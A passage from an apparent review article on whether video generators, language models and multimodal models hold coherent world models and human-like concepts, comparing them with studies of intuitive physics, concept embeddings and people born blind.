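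When the prompt described the ball ending up in a tray, the ball did so in 98–100% of videos for six of the seven models. A neutral prompt lowered the rate by 33 to 96 percentage points across the seven. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same worry, that a generated apple may fall only because the text describes it falling.

A scene's apparent gravity also varied with the length of the clip, and was 5.6 to 7.3 times as strong in a three-second clip as in an eight-second one. If a generator stretched the same event to fill the clip, the ratio would be (8/3)², or 7.1. The gravity of 3.6 in the dropped-ball example might therefore depend mostly on how long a video the user asked for.

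*Apple-π* (2026) also suggests that video models have trouble carrying a state from one event to the next. It found that they generally did worse when several laws acted in sequence, with the result of one as the starting point for the next, than when a single law applied. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

The information may still be present inside the networks. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), linear probes on three video generators recovered a flying ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 and its starting velocity with an R² between 0.88 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks were processing finished videos of the ball, so only changing the encoded velocity could show whether they use it to produce new motion.

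### Surprise at impossible events

A generator may also represent an event correctly and draw it badly. Violation-of-expectation tests avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to draw anything. Developmental psychologists show babies possible and impossible events and time how long they look, on the assumption that they look longer at what surprises them. Researchers can measure something similar in a network:

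surprise = distance between the predicted features and the features of what actually appears

Meta's V-JEPA learns by predicting abstract internal descriptions, called features, of the hidden parts of a video instead of predicting their pixels. It can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. Researchers have also used a later version, V-JEPA 2, to control robots.

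In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, such as a video in which an object vanishes behind a screen. V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs from a test called IntPhys, but in only 66% and 62% of pairs from two other tests. Guessing would give 50%. Networks that predict pixels, and multimodal language models that answered in text, scored closer to chance. Even a V-JEPA model trained on about a week of unique video did better than chance.

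This is good evidence that watching alone can teach a network some regularities about objects, such as that they continue to exist when out of sight. The network's expectations could still be rough. A vanished object violates even a rough expectation, but a ball that takes 20 frames to fall instead of 12 might not. *IntPhys 2*, published later in 2025, uses more varied and complex scenes. Most models performed at about chance on it, while people were almost always right.

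*LikePhys* (2025) adapts the idea to video generators. It uses pairs of simulated videos, one physically possible and one impossible, from 12 scenarios, including a dropped ball, a swinging pendulum and a moving shadow. It counts how often a generator treats the impossible video as more likely. Such a test can detect expectations that the generator's own videos violate, so a good score doesn't show that the generator can produce the right outcome without two videos to compare.

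### Veo 3 on tasks it was not trained for

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a broad claim for video models. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. They made 18,384 videos for 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove them from a scene in a sensible order, show how air resistance affects a fall, and move a circle through a maze without crossing the walls. Its developers had not trained it specifically for these tasks.

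For the informal tasks, the researchers made 12 videos per task, judged success themselves, and counted any success as a sign that the ability exists. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 solved 78% within ten tries, while its predecessor Veo 2, released months earlier, solved 14%. Repeated tries help a lot, as with the pictures that OpenAI picked from about eight attempts. If the tries are independent, a 14% chance of success per video is enough to solve 78% of mazes within ten tries (1 − 0.86¹⁰). Somebody also has to recognise the correct video.

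Veo 3 also worked with a language model that rewrites the user's instruction, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that this model probably solved some tasks, such as the Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the robot navigation task or the symmetry task from the picture alone, so the video model probably helped solve those.

When completing visual analogies, Veo 3 could change an object's colour or size correctly, but it did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. The model must therefore have a systematic bias. It separated objects from their surroundings better on a green background than on a white one, perhaps because many training videos use green screens. Rewording the symmetry task changed the success rate by up to 64 percentage points.

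Wiedemer and colleagues argue that such results are a lower limit, because the model might do better with a better prompt. That is true of any single task, but a model that represented the pattern and the mirror line would ideally give the same answer however the user phrased the request. This much sensitivity to wording is therefore also evidence against a stable representation. The study tested a model from 2025 and didn't measure physical predictions.

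### Rooms, maps and sketches

In spatial tests, the model has to combine partial views of a place into a layout and answer questions about parts that no single view shows. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor scenes. The questions include how big a room is, which of several objects is nearest to the stove, and which way to turn on the way to the sofa. People averaged 79%, and the best model at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged about 45%.

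The researchers also had models place the objects they had seen on a ten-by-ten grid, as a cognitive map of the room. Gemini got the relative positions of objects that were close together right 64% of the time, but was less accurate for objects farther apart. It seemed to have several good local maps but no reliable map of the whole room. Drawing the grid before answering improved its judgements of relative distance by ten percentage points, while reasoning step by step in words did not help overall.

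Training has since narrowed the gap. In November 2025 a team that included some of VSI-Bench's creators reported Cambrian-S, a model trained on spatial questions about videos. It gained about 30 points on the benchmark but still did poorly when it had to count or recall objects across videos lasting hours. Some of the progress may come from shortcuts. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only on the text of such benchmarks could answer many questions without the video, because rooms and furniture have typical sizes and numbers. They removed some of the questions and published a version of VSI-Bench whose answers depend more on the video.

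If a drawn map helps, a model that can produce pictures might reason better by sketching intermediate steps. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026), using BAGEL, an open model that generates text and images. They trained copies of it to solve seven kinds of problem. Some copies described each intermediate state in words, some drew it, and some reasoned without doing either.

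Drawing helped when the model had to work out how a folded, punched sheet of paper would look unfolded, follow changes to a group of objects, or predict where a bouncing ball would end up. It also helped the model picture stacks of cubes from a new side and answer some questions about real scenes. To reach similar accuracy on paper folding, the copies that drew needed less than a quarter as many training examples as those that used words. Drawing did not help with mazes or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid.

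Wu and colleagues explain the pattern with a limit on how much intermediate pictures can reduce uncertainty about the next step:

benefit ≤ the smaller of (information the pictures give about the state, information the next step needs about the state)

A maze solver needs little more than the coordinates of one point, so a picture adds almost nothing. As a check, the coordinates were hidden in the model's written reasoning, and probes were trained to read them from its internal activity. The probes did no better than guessing on an untrained network, worked better on the original BAGEL, and were almost perfect after BAGEL was trained on mazes. The model could apparently keep track of its position without writing or drawing it.

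For the cube stacks, the researchers compared the shapes in the intermediate views with the correct ones, ignoring colour. More than half of the drawn views were right, while the written ones were almost always wrong. The same network therefore represented the stacks better in pictures than in words, although half of these views only required mirroring a view that the model already had. The result also depends on training the model for each task, so it doesn't show that ordinary chat models benefit from sketching. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, without such training, solved 99.3% of the Sokoban problems but only 25.6% of the paper-folding ones.

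### Valid routes through impossible streets

A set of local rules can give many correct answers without describing a single consistent world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models' next turns were almost always legal, so they had learned the city very well as judged by the share of legal moves, the test that Li, Hopkins and colleagues first applied to Othello-GPT.

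The researchers then tested whether the models had a consistent record of where the taxi was. Suppose that two different routes, r₁ and r₂, bring it to the same corner on the way to the same destination. The options from there don't depend on how it arrived, so for every possible continuation:

legal after r₁ = legal after r₂

Routes that end at different corners should eventually allow different continuations. The models often violated both conditions. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a model's directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which ran over other streets at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets reduced one model's success rate from nearly 100% to 67%, because detours took it to places where its local rules were no longer consistent with each other.

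Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the question to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted future positions well. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and to one over the square of the distance:

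F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The formula they found made no physical sense, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. Predicting orbits doesn't require the concept of force, since Kepler described planetary motion accurately decades before Newton explained it. A network without Newton's law might therefore still have a good world model of positions and speeds. But the variation between samples suggests that the network used different rules for different cases, with no single substitute for the law.

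The two studies give coherence a practical meaning. In a coherent world model, the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so two histories that lead to the same state must lead to the same predictions. Such a model can still have an incomplete state or a wrong rule for predicting from it. A generator that always used a gravity of 3.6 would have a coherent but false model of falling, and its mistakes would be predictable. A generator whose gravity changes with clip length has no such model, unless clip length only sets the playback speed. The inconsistent bounces rule out that explanation for most of the generators that Li and colleagues could test this way.

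### People's own physics

One reply is that people's understanding of physics is also partial and often wrong. Around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew a path that continued to curve, although the ball would go straight. Other people believe that an object dropped by someone walking falls straight down, when it keeps moving forward as it falls. Nobody concludes from these errors that people have no representation of the world. If having a world model required knowing Newton's laws, most adults and all small children would lack one too.

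This is a good objection to treating exact physics as the standard. Motamed and colleagues, for instance, compare generated videos with recordings to a precision that no person could match by drawing. People may also have conflicting rules. In experiments from the 1980s, they judged the paths of balls better in animations than in still drawings. Similarly, some networks recognise impossible events that generators still produce.

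The objection is weaker against tests of consistency. Someone who believes that the ball curves after leaving the tube can make the same mistake on the next trial, and a taxi driver who meets a closed street usually finds another route. But people also lose track of turns in unfamiliar cities, and few studies give them the exact task the models had. A fairer comparison would have people predict how the same balls roll and bounce from a single picture, then check whether one set of mistaken beliefs explains all their answers.

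## Comparing models' concepts with people's

Concepts are easier to compare than predictions about rolling balls, because researchers can ask people and models exactly the same questions. People have stroked dogs and ridden in cars, while models have only records of them. If both sort dogs and cars in the same way, experience may matter less for concepts than it seems to. Any differences may show what is missing from the records.

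### The odd-one-out task

The respondent gets three objects and picks the one that differs most from the others. In an example from *VICE* (2022), the objects are a suit, a flamingo and a car, and picking the flamingo means judging the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. The question doesn't mention any property, so the respondent has to decide what matters, and the third object affects that decision. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

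An embedding summarises many such choices. Each object gets a vector x, and the dot product of two vectors (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) measures how similar the objects are. For a dog, a cat and a car, the chance that the respondent pairs the dog with the cat is:

p(dog, cat) = exp(x_dog · x_cat) / (exp(x_dog · x_cat) + exp(x_dog · x_car) + exp(x_cat · x_car))

If the dot product is 3 for the dog and the cat and 1 for the other two pairs, the chance of pairing the dog with the cat is e³ / (e³ + e + e) = 20.1 / 25.5, or about 0.79. If the car is replaced with a lion, whose dot product is 3 with the cat and 2 with the dog, the chance falls to 0.42, although the vectors for the dog and the cat haven't changed.

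A computer fits the vectors so that the respondents' choices are as probable as possible. No entry can be negative, as in Mahner and colleagues' analysis of vision networks, so each dimension works like a property. Most entries are close to zero, and researchers label a dimension after the objects with the highest values on it.

Two embeddings may have different dimensions, so researchers often compare distances instead. This is representational similarity analysis. They list the distance d between every pair of items in each system and correlate the two lists:

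score = correlation, over all pairs (i, j), of d₁(i, j) and d₂(i, j)

For 48 objects, each list has 1,128 distances. A high score means that items close together in one system tend to be close together in the other, but the two systems can still rate individual items very differently. A system that rated every object's weight backwards, with feathers heaviest and anvils lightest, would have the same distances as one that rated them correctly.

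### What two early models chose

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Both models are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short definitions, while Gemini received photographs. Each model answered about 4.7 million triplets, only 0.44% of those possible with the 1,854 everyday objects used. These were the same triplets that 12,340 people had answered online with photographs.

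The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier work had found 66 for people. Of these, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly (above 0.4) with a human dimension. Animals, food, vehicles and electronics appeared in all three embeddings. When the researchers used the embeddings to sort objects into 18 categories, they got 87.1% right with the human embedding, 83.4% with GPT-3.5's and 78.3% with Gemini's, even though Gemini was given pictures and GPT-3.5 was not.

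In the study, Gemini's 66-dimension embedding predicted new choices made by Gemini at 85.9% of the best possible accuracy. This figure measures how well the embedding summarises Gemini's behaviour, not how well it predicts people's choices.

The main difference was that people relied more on appearance than the models did. The human embedding had separate dimensions for red, white and black, and others for tubes, grids and curved shapes. Neither model had a dimension for any particular colour, although Gemini had some for shape and crowding. The models divided kinds of object more finely, with GPT-3.5 separating frozen treats from hot drinks and livestock from wild animals. People's choices also depended on more properties at once. It took 7 to 13 dimensions per object to reproduce nearly all of the human embedding's predictive power, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5's and 2 to 10 for Gemini's.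 *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that Llama 3 70B diverged from people on visually grounded dimensions.

A model can have information about colour even if a colour dimension is missing from its choices. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours and pairs of sounds. The ratings reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that describes musical pitch. In the odd-one-out task, nobody asked the models about colour, and GPT-3.5's definitions of the objects mostly described what kind of thing each one was. Du and colleagues report that descriptions of the individual photographs bring a language model's choices closer to people's. But Gemini had the photographs themselves and still made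 little use of colour. It may have represented the red of a fire engine and given it no weight, but its choices alone can't establish whether it did.

The similarities between objects implied by a model's choices can also differ from those in its internal activity. Du and colleagues compared the two in open models, using 48 objects. The correlation was 0.55 in Llama 3.1 and only 0.38 in the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. For Qwen2-VL, the researchers measured activity only in the image encoder, while the model's choices also depended on the language model that receives the encoder's output. The choices matched people's similarity judgments much better than the encoder did (0.70 against 0.42), so the language model probably supplied part of the human-like structure.

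### Comparisons with brain activity

Du and colleagues also compared the embeddings with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) brain scans of four people looking at natural scenes. fMRI measures changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. For each embedding, the researchers estimated every scene's value on the 66 dimensions and calculated the distances between scenes. They then correlated these distances with the distances between patterns of brain activity, one small region at a time. Gemini's dimensions matched the brain about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well. The match was best in areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places.

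The 60% figure depends on the method. When the researchers used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain directly, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 90% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's nearly equalled the human ones. Both comparisons used dimensions derived from the models' choices, not the models' internal activity.

Sentences can produce a match with the brain's visual areas, so a similar match from a model does not by itself show that it processes scenes as people do. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, had 63 people arrange 100 pictures by similarity on a screen and, in a separate session, arrange the pictures' captions. The averaged arrangements of pictures and captions correlated at 0.78, although individual people's arrangements correlated at only 0.16. The picture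 arrangements predicted other people's brain activity as they viewed the scenes with a correlation of up to 0.363, and the caption arrangements did almost as well, at 0.353. The captions still predicted activity in visual areas when the researchers used only arrangements by people who had not yet seen the pictures. Those people could draw on a lifetime of seeing when they read the captions. GPT-3.5 had no such experience, yet its dimensions also matched the brain fairly well.

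Finer comparisons show larger differences. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, a conference abstract, examines units in artificial networks that respond selectively to faces, places or bodies. No network predicted a person's responses as well as other people's brains did. For example, the networks' units did not reproduce the human face area's roughly equal response to human and animal faces, or the place area's weaker response to a scene when people are in it.

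### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Du and colleagues studied objects and let the respondents choose which properties mattered. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead compared how people and models rated particular properties of about 4,442 words, including abstract ones such as "justice". The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The human ratings came from two published collections, the Glasgow Norms (829 people) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 people).

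Seven of the dimensions, including how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to imagine, did not involve any particular sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience what a word refers to through touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight or interoception, and five covered actions of the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, and the rest of the head. These 11 dimensions concern sensorimotor features, the parts of a concept related to sensing or acting.

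People disagree with each other about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with people to individual people's agreement with each other. They counted the dimensions on which they found no credible evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
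| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The decline is unlikely to be a statistical artifact. The researchers compared 22,730 pairs of people on each Glasgow dimension, but only 105 on each sensory dimension and 196 on each motor dimension. Smaller samples make a real difference harder to detect, so if anything they favored the models on the sensory and motor dimensions.

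But the table also shows that the title's claim oversimplifies the results for GPT-4, which accounts for all six of the sensory and motor matches. On touch, sight and actions of the hand or arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more than they agreed with each other. GPT-4 has no hands, so records must contain information about which words involve hands.

Representational similarity analysis gave similar but less regular results. For the two OpenAI models, the match with people was only slightly lower on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but much lower on the motor dimensions. For the two Google models, the match was much lower on both the sensory and the motor dimensions, which did not differ significantly from each other.

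When Xu and colleagues asked models how much they experienced something through a sense or an action, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers then asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. People were therefore describing their own experience, while the models were predicting what people would say. A model's score measures how accurate those predictions were, and a high score is not evidence that the model experiences anything.

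### What training with images improved

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether the newer models improved most on dimensions related to sight. For each dimension, they measured how closely people's ratings correlated with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily people can imagine something and almost zero for taste. Across the 18 dimensions, this correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and about 26% in Gemini's over PaLM 2. Performance on touch also improved, perhaps because people can often see that something is rough or soft.

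In a commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome language models as a way to separate what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts. Commercial models are poorly suited to this. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model's training for anyone to separate the causes. Some of GPT-4's gains also have little to do with sight. Xu and colleagues correlated the ratings of pairs of individual respondents, then compared GPT-3.5's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. The gap was largest for taste, at 2.79 standard deviations of those correlations. GPT-4's gap for taste was 0.05. Pictures of food could explain part of the improvement, but so could more text or better training.

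Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-4. Since DeepSeek-V3 was trained on text without images, a model doesn't need images to reach roughly GPT-4's overall level. To isolate the effect of images, researchers would have to train two networks with the same design on the same text, and give images to only one.

The OpenAI ratings date from mid-2023, and models have changed a great deal since. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* asked newer models to rate the similarity of pairs of items. It found that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to people's overall semantic structure, but that the models had trouble reproducing the variation between individual people. The overall match doesn't establish that the gap in ratings of movement has closed, because a model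 can rate "throw" as similar to "catch" without correctly rating how much either involves the torso.

Open models allow a broader comparison of training methods. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 of them triplets of names from a set of 128 objects. They asked which of two objects was more like a third, and fitted an embedding to each model's answers. They then rotated, scaled and shifted the embedding to fit the human one as well as possible, and calculated:

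R² = 1 − (variation in the human embedding left unexplained / total variation in the human embedding)

The best predictor of a high R² was instruction tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow requests. Considered alone, pretraining on images made no difference. After the researchers accounted for other features of the models, it predicted a slightly lower R², but the effect was only just statistically significant, and few of the models had trained on images. Xu and colleagues' result may still be right, since training on pictures could improve a model's ratings of touch and sight without changing which objects it groups together.

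The effect of instruction tuning may also be weaker evidence about concepts than it seems. A model without this tuning often continues a question instead of answering it, and this poor handling of the task may be why its embedding is less human-like. Studdiford and colleagues describe all their evidence as correlational.

### How vividly a model claims to imagine

Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in *Offline World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents*, compared people's and models' reports of imagination. They took data from two questionnaires in which people imagine something, such as a rainbow at sunrise or the appearance of a bonfire, and rate how vivid the image is. They gave the same questions to six Gemma and Llama models. For each group of respondents, they drew a network that linked two items if respondents who rated one as vivid tended to rate the other as vivid, after allowing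 for all the other items. They then checked whether the same items had the strongest links in different groups.

The median correlation between human groups was 0.66 on one questionnaire and 0.76 on the other, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 between models and people. On the visual questionnaire, people's networks divided into four to six clusters that roughly followed its themes, while five of the six models produced a single cluster when they answered each item separately. Ranjan and Odegaard conclude that people and models organise their background knowledge of the world differently.

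Some of the human agreement comes from overlapping groups. On the second questionnaire, the human comparisons were Florida with London and each of these with the two combined. Florida with London, the only comparison without shared participants, gave 0.43, still well above the models' 0.09.

A bigger problem is the source of the variation between respondents. The human networks reflect differences between people with different imaginations. To get a similar range, the researchers gave each model 200 invented personalities and ran each personality five times, once with no instruction about imagery and once with each of four instructions. One instruction said the respondent could not form mental images at all. That would lower every rating together, which may be why so many of the models' items formed one cluster. People also remember their earlier answers when they fill in a questionnaire,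 and some of the models produced more human-like clusters when they were given theirs. The experiment shows that these models simulate a human population badly. Any conclusion about their world models also requires assuming that vividness ratings depend on a world model, and a model's reports about itself are weak evidence for that.

### Training a model on human dimensions

If models use the wrong properties, developers could train them on the right ones. E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-VL vision-language models in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*. For each triplet, they removed the 66 human dimensions one at a time and found the one whose removal most changed the predicted choice. They then had a language model write an explanation based on that dimension, and trained Qwen3-VL on the explanation and the human choice.

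| Qwen3-VL model | Answering at once | Reasoning first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The percentages are the share of people's choices that the model matched on new triplets. Guessing would match 33.3%, and because people disagree with each other, even the best predictor would match only about 68.7%. Training therefore closed 29% of the remaining gap to that limit for the model with 8 billion parameters, but only 6% for the largest. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports a higher match, 61.7%, for its own model, which was developed from human choices.

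Without training, the largest model was barely better than chance when it answered at once, but matched people 55.4% of the time when it reasoned first. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so how human-like its concepts appear depends heavily on how researchers question it. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) had raised this problem for earlier models by comparing different ways of measuring the same 30 concepts. It argued that people's answers on different tasks fit one underlying structure, while the models' answers did not.

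Telling the smallest model which dimension mattered most reduced its accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0%. E and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn the dimensions in training. But the training doesn't necessarily teach it people's reasons, because the participants never gave any. A language model wrote the explanations by elaborating on a dimension inferred from a fitted embedding. The researchers also report that training increased the match with brain activity. They set negative changes to almost zero because they considered them tiny, so their brain maps can't show where the match decreased.

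### Are the models only echoing people?

Models learn from what people write, so one objection is that their judgements will resemble people's whether or not they understand anything. Studdiford and colleagues have evidence for this. They tested FastText, a much smaller and older system that gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text. Its vectors matched the human embedding notably well, while GPT-5.4, which is far more capable, matched it less well than some open models with much lower scores on other tests. Much of the similarity between everyday objects can evidently be learned from which words occur together. The close match between pictures and captions in Simkova and colleagues' study also suggests this.

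The objection is right that a human-like embedding is not evidence of experience. But a model that "echoes" people might either repeat judgements it has read or use what people have written to make new ones. Nobody has written down answers to millions of triplets such as suit, flamingo and car, so repetition can't explain the odd-one-out results. Repetition could matter more in Xu and colleagues' study, because both collections of human ratings are public and may have been in the training data. But copying should then have helped with smell and movement as much as with pleasantness, and for most of the models it didn't.

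A more careful version of the objection predicts that models will match people on subjects people write about a lot and fail on those they write about little. The weak results for movement fit this prediction. Xu and colleagues suggest either that people seldom describe their movements or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body. More text should narrow the gap if the problem is a shortage of descriptions, but not if a body is necessary. GPT-4's success with the hand and arm suggests that descriptions can supply at least part of what is missing, but its weaker results on most of the other motor dimensions are consistent with both explanations.

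Similar structure also doesn't show how a respondent reaches a judgement. A child might pair a drinking glass with an egg because she has broken both. A text model might pair them because "crack" and "shatter" appear near both words, and a vision model might pair them because both are smooth and curved. All three choices would count equally towards a fragile, smooth or kitchen dimension, depending on which other objects were grouped with them. To test the reason for a pairing, researchers mostly have to vary the objects when they study people, but in a network they could look for the state that represents fragility, change it, and see whether the model still pairs the glass with the egg.

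Unfamiliar objects would make a better test than familiar ones, because nobody has described them yet. An experimenter could make a set of objects that look alike but differ in weight, stiffness and warmth to the touch. Some people would handle the objects, while others and a model would be given only the same photographs. If handling changes people's choices, the model's choices should match those of the people who saw photographs, not those of the people who held the objects. The experimenter could then give the model descriptions written by the people who held the objects, and measure how much this reduces the difference.

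## People and animals deprived of one kind of experience

Blindness from birth separates description from experience, much as giving people photographs of objects that others have held does. A person born blind hears others talk about colours, glances and sunsets but never sees them, so her knowledge of them must come from language, her other senses or reasoning. If she knows as much about something visual as sighted people do, then sight isn't necessary for knowing it, and a text model's lack of sight doesn't by itself show that the model lacks that knowledge.

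The philosopher John Locke expected a blind person to know very little about colour. He argued that someone who had learned that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact and still believe that yellow was a texture. Ibn Tufayl, a scholar in 12th-century Andalusia, imagined the opposite in a passage that opens *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*. His blind man learns the colours of his town from descriptions, then gains his sight and finds nothing that contradicts what he believed. The only changes are that he has a new visual world and feels great joy. A similar modern thought experiment concerns Mary, a scientist who has never seen colour.

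### Verbs of seeing

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar verbs are in meaning. Each participant judged 2,041 pairs, which took six to eight hours over several weeks. The researchers included vegetable names written as verbs ("to carrot") to check that participants were paying attention. Another 266 sighted people rated the pairs online, as a reference.

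For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the blind group's average ratings correlated with the reference at 0.81, and the sighted group's at 0.84. For verbs for giving off light, such as "glow" and "flash", the correlations were 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the sighted group. Both groups distinguished verbs for brief looks from verbs for long ones, and arranged the light verbs by how intense and steady the light is.

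Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the blind participants knew only which words tend to occur together, for three reasons. Similarity ratings correlate with performance on other tasks, such as deciding whether a robin is a bird. Blind people also define and use visual words sensibly, and blind and sighted people use the same brain regions when they reason about sentences with verbs of seeing. The first two reasons also apply to a language model, which can classify robins and define "peek". Both blind people and language models may get some of the meaning from grammar. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman pointed out that people say "look at" but not "see at", and proposed that children use such clues to meaning.

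Landau and Gleitman also studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old who acted on these words as well as saying them. When told to look, she held out her hands. When asked to stop her mother from seeing an object, she put it in her pocket. Kelli could connect a visual word to an action and to another person's point of view, which similarity ratings don't test.

### Told or inferred

Blind people could learn how things look by remembering what sighted people say ("elephants are grey") or by working it out from other knowledge. To find out which matters more, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

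If blind people relied mainly on descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to describe. The researchers measured ease of description with an index that is high when sighted people use few words for their piles of cards and use the same words as each other.

| Property | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
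| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The results showed the opposite order. Blind and sighted participants' sortings shared about 66% of their variation for shape but only 12% for colour, based on the squared correlations. Every blind participant was distinguishable from the sighted group on colour.

The blind participants' other answers suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. Between 30% and 50% of them said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so the blind participants were right more often. When participants had to choose the odd shape out of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65% of the sighted picked the parrot, but 63% of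 the blind picked the giraffe, the only mammal.

This method works poorly for colour because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. Colour is easy to describe, but people may seldom mention an animal's colour in conversation. In a reply that drew on film and television subtitles, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's language is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If they are right, the poor result for colour is weaker evidence about whether blind people remember descriptions, because they may not have heard many descriptions of animals' colours.

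Blind people understand an object's colour better when there is a reason for it. *Blind people can't see color* (National Eye Institute, 2021) describes research in which people born blind understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this to man-made objects in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours 60 objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours was useful for only one of each pair. Both groups and GPT-4 estimated more colours for that object. The blind group's estimates correlated at 0.82 with other people's ratings of how much having many colours would help the object do its job.

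Individual blind participants' estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group and at 0.50 with GPT-4's. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that the model and blind people learn from language in partly different ways. Their comparison within pairs supports this less clearly. The within-pair differences in number of colours correlated at 0.60 between GPT-4 and the blind group, 0.51 between the blind and sighted groups, and only 0.23 between GPT-4 and the sighted group. With 30 pairs, the first two correlations are too close to rank, but they don't suggest that the blind group was closer to the sighted group than to GPT-4.

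Hauptman and colleagues describe this GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues, in their study of word ratings, counted GPT-4 among the models trained on images. A blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours get children's attention. Asked about the manual, GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", a phrase that fits a sighted person better than a text model.

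Models can also rely on memory more than people can. GPT-4 gives pink as the colour of an axolotl, an arbitrary fact that has to be learned from someone else. In one of the earlier studies, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow. Blind people therefore seem to make up for limited information with theories about why things look as they do, while a model may need such theories less because it has read so many descriptions.

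### Two stores of colour knowledge

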